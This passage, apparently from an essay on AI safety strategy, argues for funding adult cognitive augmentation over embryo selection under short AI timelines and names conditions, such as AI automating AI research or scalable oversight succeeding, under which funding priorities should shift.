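A method that improved reasoning in healthy adults would matter almost as much, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. If it cut the preparation time from 25 years to 10, the chance of being ready in time would rise from 18 to 50 per cent if the median wait is 10 years, and from 0.3 to 10 per cent if it is 3 years. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* favours adult augmentation for this reason. While forecasts remain short, adult methods should get most of any money spent on augmentation, even though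 there is less evidence that they could work.

Human augmentation's share of funding should fall if AI takes over AI research and development isn't halted, or if scalable oversight keeps working on models far more capable than their supervisors. Independent tests showing that genetic scores predict little of the difference between siblings would count against embryo selection in particular. If AI developers began to use results from partial brain emulations, funders should stop supporting work on how the brain learns, unless a complete emulation would be finished before the AI that those results made possible.
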